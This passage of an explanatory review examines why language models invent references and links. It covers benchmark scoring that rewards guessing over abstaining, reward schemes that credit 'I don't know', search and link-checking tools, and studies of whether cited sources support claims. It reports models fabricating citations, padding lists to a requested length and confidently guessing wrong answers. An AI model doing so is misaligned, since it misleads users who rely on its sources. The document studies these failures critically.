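| All ten | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | −5.2 |
| The first four | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Without a penalty, the full list scores much higher. With the penalty, the model should stop after four references. It then avoids 3.3 false references but also leaves out 2.7 real ones, and no choice of threshold removes that trade-off unless the model's confidence becomes more informative.

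Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real user chats out of ten. Under its guidelines, an admission of ignorance would probably get 3 or 4, because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on the other 52 percent. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 3, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56, both below the 0 points for a model that always abstained.

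In a later run for the *Nature* paper, GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent of questions right and 20.8 percent wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2 percent. Kalai and colleagues then added one instruction, telling the model that only correct answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure. Abstentions fell to 1.5 percent, right answers rose to 21.8 percent, and wrong answers rose to 76.7 percent. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

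### Objections to the scoring argument

The 2025 paper acknowledges that the mathematics of guessing is trivial. It is harder to show that benchmark scores shape what models do. Developers don't necessarily train on these scores, and OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument for an indirect effect is that developers use the scores to choose data, methods and models, so a technique that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy is unlikely to be kept.

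Kalai and colleagues tested part of this reply by having models answer each question twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. The table gives points per 100 SimpleQA questions. The models were not told how they would be scored.

| Model | Right answers, unchecked | Right answers, checked | Right minus wrong, unchecked | Right minus wrong, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
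| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises every score that penalises errors. This supports the claim that judging models by accuracy discourages such techniques, but it doesn't show that any developer has rejected one for that reason.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and hold back elsewhere. In the experiment, the check improved the score at every penalty, though at zero the team used a different check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. Knowing the penalty doesn't help much if a model is overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

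The paper also acknowledges that users rarely state a penalty, and that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. They leave no room for a partial reference. For example, a model could cite a 2005 paper by Fader and others on customer value and state that it cannot supply the journal. This would be more useful than no answer or an invented volume number, but a test that requires complete references would mark it wrong.

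OpenAI's paper argues that larger models and web search will not make the problem disappear, because some questions have no available answer and right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess when a search fails. For example, no model can find ten trials of a treatment that researchers have tested only four times.

None of the ten benchmarks tests references, a weakness the paper doesn't address. Most consist of multiple-choice questions, mathematics or programming. The argument applies to references only if a habit of guessing carries over from those tasks, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

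### Requests for a fixed number

One of the ten benchmarks, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count. A similar program checking a request for eight papers would pass a list of five real papers and three invented ones, but fail a list of only the five real papers.

Naser's prompt required at least eight papers but allowed only ones the model was confident exist. A model that can recall only five such papers has to break one of the two rules. Seifi and Seyfi's medical prompt created the same conflict. High rates of invented references under such prompts show how models resolve the conflict, but not how often the same models would invent a reference if a short list were acceptable.

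Naser concludes that citation hallucination is "induced, not intrinsic". His evidence is a control condition in which the models explained the same topics and produced no references in 3,030 responses. But the control prompt included the instruction "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the question repeated the point. Models that follow instructions would produce no references under this prompt, so the result doesn't show what they would do without the instruction. His software also applied a stricter test in this condition, counting a reference only if it had at least two of three features, such as an author with a year and the name of a journal. It would have missed a passing mention of "Smith et al.".

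A proper control would ask an ordinary question without mentioning citations. Naboulsi's plain prompt comes closer, and 67.7 percent of the answers contained a reference, but it isn't a clean test either because his questions were already about particular works. Both studies support the weaker conclusion that the request strongly affects how many references a model invents. Neither establishes how often a model invents one when nobody has mentioned sources.

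### What changed between versions

Post-training may explain some differences between models, such as the short lists and low rates of false references from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Naser suggests that OpenAI trained these models to cite only when confident, and GPT-5-mini's frequent abstentions on SimpleQA make this more believable. But according to the earlier reconstruction, most of their references came from lists that Naser supplied, which would lower the rate even if the models were not cautious. The software may also have failed to read some of their answers. The published totals are not detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

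Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave fewer references than Haiku 3.5, but a larger share of them were false. The number of false references barely changed, rising from 3,781 to 3,885, while the number that passed fell by a quarter, from 3,964 to 2,949. The pattern is the same but milder at Naser's more lenient threshold. Selective abstention should have the opposite effect, reducing false references more than good ones.

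Naser's explanations include safety training that made Haiku 4.5 more hesitant about facts in general but no less willing to provide references when asked. Anthropic may also have removed scholarly records from the training data, or may have missed the decline in citation accuracy because it did not measure it during development. Any of these could be right, because the comparison is between two finished products that differ in many ways. Only the developer could change one stage of training at a time to test them separately.

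### Rewarding "I don't know"

Experiments that change the reward are better evidence, because the rest of the training can stay the same. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a right-or-wrong reward with one that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for an error. The training software samples several answers to each question and makes the model more likely to give those that score above the average.

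Suppose a model can't answer a question, and six of its eight sampled answers are wrong while two are "I don't know". A right-or-wrong reward gives all eight a score of 0, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward gives each wrong answer −1 and each abstention 0. The average is −0.75, so abstentions score above average, errors score below it, and training favours abstention. In the experiment, abstention rose steadily on questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

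Other teams have made the balance between answering and abstaining adjustable. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) replaces the −1 with a penalty that developers can set, and suggests 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. By the formula above, a model facing a penalty of 100 should answer only when it is more than 99 percent confident. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead varies the reward for abstaining, and reports that this directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations across several models and datasets. *I-CALM* (2026) tries to encourage abstention without retraining the model.

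If the incentive to say "I don't know" is too strong, all eight sampled answers can be "I don't know". They then score the same, so training has nothing to reinforce, even when the model could have answered. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) examines this kind of collapse and proposes a fix. *KARL* (2026) criticises fixed three-way rewards and adjusts the reward to what the model seems able to answer.

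These experiments mostly use questions with one known answer, which makes grading easy. Grading references requires checking whether each work exists, and a grader that treats every failed search as an invention will penalize a model for citing real but obscure papers. A model trained with that grader would probably learn to cite famous papers.

Two recent projects avoid the problem by training models that search. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a small model that learns to find the paper a published passage cites. The model trained on 350 passages, with eight attempts at each and a reward only for the right paper. It can name only papers that it finds in the index Semantic Scholar, so it can't invent one. But it gets no credit for declining to answer, so its errors should tend to be real papers, but the wrong ones. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards abstention and also uses a language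 model to score whether the cited documents support the answer. It penalizes irrelevant citations, because a model could otherwise get the full score by citing everything it found.

Released models still differ greatly in how often they abstain. In AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right. The website Live in the Future reports rates of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 got 57 percent of the questions right, so it answered about 37 percent wrongly and declined to answer only about 6 percent. Some models also abstain far more than others with references, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Topaz's test.

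## Does search stop models from inventing sources?

A model that can search the web can look for a paper instead of guessing a reference or admitting that it doesn't know one. Search seems to prevent most invented references, but it leaves many errors in the details of real ones. How well it works depends largely on whether the model actually searches, and on whether the model or ordinary software writes the final reference.

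### From question to reference

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search for five recent papers on RFM analysis, the customer-ranking method from the first section. The model has to decide whether to search, then write a query, read the results, choose papers and write the references. A false reference can enter at any of these steps.

Usually nothing forces the model to search. It can send a request to a search engine through the chatbot's software, or it can write the references from memory. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for the full references. With search switched on, the models used it for 97.4 percent of the requests. GPT-5 skipped it for 12 percent of the most famous papers. It wrote 49 references without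 searching, nearly all to famous papers, and got 85.1 percent of the fields right, compared with 91.7 percent for famous papers overall.

A search can fail because the model searches for the wrong paper. If it searched for "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", the invented title from Niimi's test, it would presumably find real papers on similar subjects. It might then cite one of those, or keep the invented title and attach a real paper's link to it.

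Search results may also lack details the model needs. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per reference, Claude 10 and Gemini 8, but a web page can give a paper's title and authors without its volume or page numbers. Some pages also repeat false references published elsewhere. The article on hardware tampering that Xu and colleagues found only in reference lists may be one. A model could copy such a reference accurately and still cite a paper that nobody can find.

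Choosing the right record is difficult when several look alike. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, models confused *Physical Review A* with *Physical Review Letters*, and gave a preprint server as the venue of a paper published at a conference. When a model finds three suitable papers but the user wants five, there is also the conflict described in the last section between returning a short list and making up the rest.

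Finally, the model still writes the reference itself, so it can combine a title it retrieved with a journal name from its training data. It can also make up a web address instead of copying one. Many sites build their addresses from a fixed pattern, such as a year followed by a few words of the title, so a made-up address can look right but not lead to a page.

### Citing without the search tool

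Training a model to search may even increase the number of false references it writes when it can't search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) tested eight open models without internet access on 90 research-level mathematics problems each. A separate AI agent then searched the web for every source mentioned in the models' reasoning. The table compares each older model with its successor.

| Models | Sources mentioned per problem | Fake sources per problem | Share fake |
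|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10% → 20% |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5% → 14% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 22% → 21% |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22% → 15% |

The researchers suspect that developers trained the newer models with search tools and rewarded them for backing up claims with what they found. Without those tools, the models would keep citing sources but would make up the references they would normally retrieve. The researchers say this hypothesis is untested. The newer models also differ from the older ones in many other ways. For example, if they write longer reasoning, they have more room to mention sources. The newer models consistently cite more, but the share of fake sources rose in only two of the four pairs.

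### Right paper, wrong details

Rao and Callison-Burch named a real paper in every prompt, so their test measures how well a model with search reports a paper it should be able to find, not how often it invents one. They asked for each reference in BibTeX, a common format for storing references, and compared nine fields with publishers' and database records. The models got 83.6 percent of the fields right, but only 50.9 percent of the references were right in every field. The table gives this second figure for each type of paper.

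| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, 2010–2022 | 60.3% | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 42.7% | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 23.0% | 28.8% | 39.3% |

Most of the errors were less serious than invention. Models left out 10.1 percent of the fields and got 3.5 percent partly right. Only 1.8 percent of the fields had contents with no identifiable source, and another 1.0 percent came from a different paper or the wrong version of the same one. Of the 1,372 references with an error, 14 took three or more fields from the wrong record.

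The scoring behind the 50.9 percent figure was too strict about titles and too lenient about authors. A usable reference could fail because its title was formatted slightly differently, yet the main scoring checked only the first author's surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, the accuracy of the author field fell from 90.7 to 79.6 percent, often because a model had found the right paper but left out some co-authors.

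Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they search, and often find the right paper but then write its details from memory. Page numbers fit this account, since they were right for 93.2 percent of famous papers but only 41.4 percent of recent ones. However, famous papers are also easier to find, and more web pages give their full details. Among AI papers, GPT-5 got 59.7 percent of fields right for those from 2025 but only 34.6 percent for those from 2026. Memory can't explain that drop, because GPT-5's training data ended before either year, and Rao and Callison-Burch attribute it to how recently search engines had indexed the papers. The companies' search tools also don't show whether a model copied a field or recalled it, so nobody knows how much of the error comes from memory.

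### Letting software write the reference

One way to avoid copying errors is to let the model choose a record but not rewrite it. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), Szeider points out that a model connected to a database can still corrupt a record while processing the results. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately vague descriptions of 104 papers listed in DBLP, a computer science index. With ordinary web search, 28.2 percent of the references were perfect, compared with 82.7 percent when software exported the chosen record directly from DBLP. With direct export, the model could still miss a paper or choose the wrong one, but it couldn't change an author's name or a page number.

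Rao and Callison-Burch's program, clibib, fetched a paper's record from the lookup service of Zotero, a reference manager. The model then used the record to revise the reference it had already written. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent, and the revision introduced errors into 0.8 percent of the fields that had been correct. When GPT-5 and Claude called clibib themselves while searching, that error rate was 4.8 percent.

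The researchers credit the better result to separating the search from the revision. But their published procedure also made the separate version easier. It looked up each paper using the web address or DOI in the test's own data, whereas a model calling the program had to find the right identifier first. Some of the advantage may come from being given the identifier. In ordinary use, someone with only a rough title would probably see a smaller improvement.

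Older tests also suggest that access to the web matters less than how a system uses it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises a 2024 study by Aljamaan and others that scored medical chatbots for false references. Bing could search the web, but it and ChatGPT 3.5 both got the worst possible score, 11 out of 11. Elicit, a research tool that retrieves papers, scored 1.

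A system that prints only retrieved records can't make up a record, though the database may contain a false one. The restriction has to cover the whole answer. If software controls only the reference list and the model writes the text above it freely, the model can still describe an invented study there.

### Links to pages that may never have existed

Many chatbots cite web pages instead of giving formal references. The largest test of such links is in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* (April 2026), by Rao, Callison-Burch and Eric Wong. Their software tried to open each link and, if that failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called a failed link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it didn't.

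They started with 53,090 links from 23 systems that had answered the 100 research questions in DRBench, a test of long research reports. They compared ten of these systems, which produced 23,269 of the links. Two were deep research agents, which run many searches in succession and write a long report, and the other eight were models with simpler search.

| System | Links | Failed to open | Hallucinated |
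|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
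| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The two agents had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight simpler systems. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch suggest that errors may build up over several rounds of search, or that an agent may blend the addresses of pages it has read. But Google's agent supplied 73 percent of the agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects its results. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 percent, lower than the average for the simpler systems.

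The comparison also gave opposite results for the two companies. Google's agent had nearly three times the rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search, while OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than any of OpenAI's four simpler systems. Two agents are too few to show what deep research does in general. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may be limited to links it has visited, which would make it like the systems in the last section that cite only retrieved records, but they couldn't inspect its design.

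The number of bad links matters to a reader as well as the rate. Google's agent gave about 113 links per question, about 15 of them hallucinated by this definition. OpenAI's agent gave 41, with one or two hallucinated.

None of the roughly 110 failed links from the four simpler OpenAI systems had an archived copy, so none counted as stale. The researchers take this as a sign that the models composed addresses instead of copying them from search results, since a real search index should include at least a few pages that have since disappeared. That inference is reasonable, but a tracking code or other addition to a real address could also prevent the archive from recognising it.

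The second and larger set of links is less informative about invention, because the researchers took the links from the search tools' results, not from the models' answers. They put 2,177 questions from ExpertQA, a collection written by specialists in 32 fields, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and collected 168,021 links, of which 8.2 percent failed to open. The models can't have invented addresses that a search engine gave them, so the failures come from outdated search indexes, unreliable websites or errors in checking. The paper gives no hallucination rate for this set.

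The share of links that fail ranges from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. These differences, too, probably reflect the websites in each field more than any tendency of the models to invent sources. The set is still a useful baseline because it shows that several percent of links can fail a check even when no model wrote them.

### Are the rates lower bounds?

The method that Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch describe counts a real page's address as hallucinated if the page has disappeared and the Wayback Machine never saved it. The Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages, so their description doesn't support their claim that the hallucination rates they report are conservative lower bounds.

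Suppose a system gives 1,000 links. Forty are invented, and another 60 lead to real pages that have since disappeared. If the archive has copies of only 45 of those 60, the method counts the other 15 as hallucinated, along with the 40 invented links. It reports a hallucination rate of 5.5 percent when the true rate is 4.0 percent. The error could be larger for DRBench, which includes questions in Chinese, because the archive covers some languages and parts of the web better than others.

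The method can also mistake a working page for a dead one and, if the archive has no copy, count it as hallucinated. In the main test, a link failed if the connection broke, the site took too long to respond or the server returned almost any error code. The researchers later opened 600 unclear links from ExpertQA in a real browser. About half of the links with connection errors, and 99 percent of those with "too many requests" errors, led to sites that were working or had only blocked the visit.

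The researchers defend their lower bound by pointing out that they never counted a link as failed when the server returned an "access forbidden" error. But in the browser test, 99.7 percent of these links led to sites that existed, so leaving them out of the failure count misses very few invented addresses.

Some errors go the other way and hide invented addresses. Many websites send visitors with a wrong address to the home page, or show an error message without returning an error code, so an invented address appears to work. The archive may also have saved one of these error pages, which would make an invented address that later fails look stale. Nobody has measured how these errors balance out, so the true rates could be higher or lower than those in the table. In their list of limitations, the researchers more accurately call the estimates approximate.

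### Giving the model a link checker

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch also built a program, urlhealth, that a model can use to check its links before it finishes an answer. The program tries to open each address and gives it one of four labels. If the page opens, the link is labelled live. If the server reports that the page doesn't exist, the program looks for a copy in the archive, and labels the link dead if there is one and probably hallucinated if there isn't. Any other response is labelled unknown.

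They gave three models the program and asked them 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The models could check their links, replace bad ones and check again. The share of links that were dead or probably hallucinated fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The final rates are very low, but the checker may not account for all of the improvement. The starting rates appear to come from the earlier ExpertQA run, which counted every link the search tools returned, while the final rates cover links that the models put in their answers. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question in the earlier run and 11 with the checker. Even among all the links it proposed in the second run, only 2.4 percent were dead or probably hallucinated, so the checker had little to correct. A fair comparison would use links from finished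 answers in both runs.

The final rates also leave out the unknown links, which made up about 20 percent of the total for Claude and GPT-5.1 and 10 percent for Gemini. In the browser test, 11 percent of such links were dead. If that share holds here, the true rate of dead links would be about 1.2 percent for Gemini and 3 percent for each of the other two.

A checker also helps only if the model responds sensibly to the results. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano went through as many as 14 rounds of correction, repeatedly proposing addresses that the checker had already rejected, and 7.5 percent of its final links were bad. Even a successful check shows only that an address opens, so a model could pass by replacing an invented link with a website's home page.

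### Counting references instead of links

Tests of formal references address more directly whether search stops models from inventing papers, but most don't record what the model searched for, or whether it searched at all. The largest is *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the orthopaedic test in which 7.1 percent of 2,736 references were fabricated. That is far below the 35.3 percent that Topaz and colleagues measured for models from 2026 without search, but the tasks were very different, so the whole gap can't be attributed to search.

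In the orthopaedic test, five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 the same 70 questions through their own paid accounts. ChatGPT could search automatically, but the researchers neither controlled nor recorded when it did, and they didn't repeat the questions with search off. Their result therefore describes the product as people use it, but doesn't measure the effect of search.

The errors suggest that ChatGPT wrote many details from memory. It merged the titles of similar studies, and 37.3 percent of the references had the wrong PubMed number, which identifies an article in the main index of medical research. Some of these numbers were off by one digit, which would be an odd mistake for a model copying from a PubMed page. Only 28 of the 350 answers had an entirely correct reference list. The fabrication rate may be too high, because the researchers counted a study as fabricated if PubMed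 didn't list it, and only one person graded each answer.

Even systems built to find papers seem to invent references when asked for long lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports a cardiology test in which no tool invented a reference when the researchers examined up to ten per request. When they asked for longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17 percent. All ten came after the eleventh place in their lists, and nine were on a broad, new topic for which the researchers had requested 22 articles. This fits the idea that a model invents references when it runs out of real ones, whether from memory or from a search.

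The best result for a specialised system comes from Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*. In April 2025 they asked five free chatbots ten questions that parents ask about a common urological operation, and requested sources. One of the chatbots was OpenEvidence, a medical system that draws its answers from published research. Two reviewers then looked up every reference.

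| Chatbot | References | Traceable, fully or partly | Fabricated | Vague mention of a guideline, or no usable reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 6 | 13 | 20 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 7 | 5 | 21 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 1 | 4 | 12 |

Gemini also fabricated no references, mainly because it rarely cited anything specific enough to be false. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 references, or 13 of 19 when mentions too vague to look up are excluded. By the second measure, ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of 12.

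It's encouraging that all 47 of OpenEvidence's references were real, but the sample is small. Even if the references were independent, a system that invents 6 percent of its references would produce 47 real ones in a row about one time in 20. It's also unclear from the article's main text which of the general chatbots searched the web, so comparing the products doesn't isolate the effect of search. Real references didn't guarantee good advice either, since OpenEvidence's answers received more warnings about patient safety than any other chatbot's.

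### The same model with search on and off

Giving the same model the same requests with and without search should provide the clearest evidence. Xu and colleagues did this with 13 models in their audit of computer science references and found no consistent benefit from search. On average, 52.7 percent of references were false with search off and 54.8 percent with it on.

The individual results make it doubtful that most of the models searched. For nine of the 13, the rate changed by less than one percentage point. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, went from 87.47 to 87.48 percent. If these models had used search results, their references should have changed more, for better or worse. Among the other four, Baidu's ERNIE improved by nearly eight points and Llama 4 got three points worse. GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5 to 59.0 percent, and a small ByteDance model's rose from 75.8 to 94.5 percent.

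Xu's team turned on search through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, and they warn that its settings may not match each company's own search system. They turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so even the large changes can't be attributed to search. They probably also discouraged searching by asking for references "based on your knowledge" of the field. The experiment shows that turning on a search setting doesn't guarantee better references, but it provides little evidence about models that search and use the results.

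Evidence from web links is more favourable to search. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch cite a 2025 medical study by Wu and others in which models without web access gave valid links only 40 to 70 percent of the time. Wu's team concluded that models with retrieval avoided invented links altogether. The DRBench results suggest that this conclusion was too optimistic, but even the worst system in DRBench had a far lower failure rate than the models without web access.

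None of these comparisons includes a model released in late 2026. One of the newer models tested is ChatGPT-5.3, from early 2026. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* covers 45 references that the model presented as listed in PubMed. Eleven were fully accurate, 19 were real but had clear errors, and the researchers couldn't verify the other 15 in PubMed. Because of repeats, the 11 accurate references came from only four different sources. The unverified share, 33 percent, is slightly higher than the 27 percent of references that Seifi and Seyfi found fabricated when they tested GPT-5.3 with browsing turned off. If ChatGPT searched for these papers, searching had no visible benefit, although one set of 45 references on a single type of injury is a very small sample.

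## When the source is real but does not support the claim

A working link and a correct reference do not guarantee that the source supports the model's claim. In 2024, an AI tool for legal research cited *Robers v. United States*, a real Supreme Court decision, for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that the court had held the opposite.

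### Measuring support

To measure support, researchers split an answer into separate claims, pair each claim with its cited source and decide whether the source states it. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence with the rates of a disease in men and in women, which counts as two claims because a source could confirm only one of the rates. Since this method does not check whether the claim itself is true, a false claim passes if its source makes the same mistake, and a true one fails if its source is about something else.

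Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Both measures describe the answer, unlike a detector's recall and precision, which describe the tool that checks it.

Suppose an answer about a blood-pressure drug makes five claims.

- The drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points. The cited trial reports this.
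- Dizziness is its most common side effect. The cited review reports this.
- It prevents one stroke in five. The cited trial measured only blood pressure.
- Two more claims, about price and dosage, have no citation.

Citations support two of the five claims, so recall is 40 percent. Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67 percent. Some studies combine the two in a score called F1:

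F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision here is 50 percent. If the model deleted the citation for strokes, precision would rise to 100 percent while recall stayed at 40 percent, so precision alone can make a poorly sourced answer look good.

It is often unclear which source belongs to which claim, because a model may put one citation at the end of a paragraph or list all its links below the answer. Wu's team counted a claim as supported if any source in the answer supported it. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) scored each sentence by its own citations, but acknowledges that this may be too strict because a citation in the next sentence often covers both sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so a source can be marked as failing to support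 claims it was never meant to support. Rates from these studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### Can a model judge support?

A long report can contain hundreds of claims, so most teams use a language model to check them against their sources. Wu's team compared GPT-4's verdicts on 284 pairs of claims and sources with those of three doctors. On average, GPT-4 agreed with a single doctor about 85 percent of the time and two doctors agreed with each other 85 percent of the time, so GPT-4 did about as well as another doctor would have. It agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88 percent of the time, but a majority verdict is easier to match because one doctor's mistake can be outvoted.

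Agreement was lower when the judge had to identify the type of error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 mini sort 50 sentences into six categories, such as incomplete citations and claims with no basis in the material the system had read. The model's choice matched the human one for 76 percent of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. Two human annotators working separately reached 0.71, so people also disagree fairly often about what counts as support.

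An average over thousands of claims can be accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong, as long as the errors in each direction roughly cancel out. Wu's team also checked for the error that matters most for its conclusions, which is marking a supported claim as unsupported. Doctors reviewed 110 of the pairs that the judge had marked unsupported, all from GPT-4 with web search, and confirmed that 105 were unsupported.

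### Medical and scientific answers

In Wu's program, SourceCheckup, GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from web pages, a third each from the Mayo Clinic's patient pages, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors), and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. In January 2024 the team put the questions to five systems and asked for sources. GPT-4 with web search did best. Its links worked 99.2 percent of the time, but its sources supported only 69.4 percent of its claims, and only 54.3 percent of its answers were fully supported. The journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), reports a similar result for the newer GPT-4o with search, with about 30 percent of claims unsupported.

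Many of these claims counted as unsupported because the answer gave no source, not because it misrepresented one. GPT-4 with search gave no source in more than 20 percent of its answers, and every claim in those answers counted as unsupported. If those answers were of average length, they account for about two thirds of the unsupported claims, and about 87 percent of the claims in the answers with sources were supported.

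Support also varied by type of question, with close to 80 percent of answers to the Mayo Clinic questions fully supported, compared with around 30 percent for Reddit. A single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, and a search could find the public page GPT-4 used to write it. Reddit questions are more open-ended and often need several sources.

OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers and gives the most relevant passages to a model, which cites them by number. Asai's team tested it on 100 computer science questions written by experts. With the passages alone, GPT-4o had a citation F1 of 31.1 percent. It reached 39.5 percent with OpenScholar's full procedure, in which the model also criticises and revises its draft and adds missing citations. A much smaller model that the team trained for the task reached 47.9 percent.

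Removing the step that reranks passages by relevance lowered the small model's score to 28.2 percent, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. Llama 3.1 8B, which had no special training, cited less accurately as the team gave it more passages, and its score fell as low as 10 percent.

### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools that search legal databases before answering. They registered 202 questions in advance, so they could not pick ones the tools got wrong. They scored every answer by hand, counting it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

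| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

LexisNexis, which makes Lexis+ AI, had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The claim was true only in that the links led to real documents. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided, probably because the search matched the name Luther.

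Other errors came from misreading the right document. Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised players' rights to the digital goods they created in the game Second Life. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, who owned the game. Reasoning errors like this one contributed to 61 percent of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations but only 28 percent of those from Lexis+ AI. Poor retrieval was the most common cause for Lexis+ AI, contributing to 47 percent of its hallucinations.

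The hallucination rates in the table include wrong answers with no false citation, so they don't measure how often citations are unsupported. They also count whole answers, so a longer answer has more chances to fail. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The questions were deliberately difficult, and the tests ran between March and May 2024. LexisNexis has since released a new version.

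### Deep research agents

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as deep research agents on 130 questions. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table shows seven of the 11 leading commercial models.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
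| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

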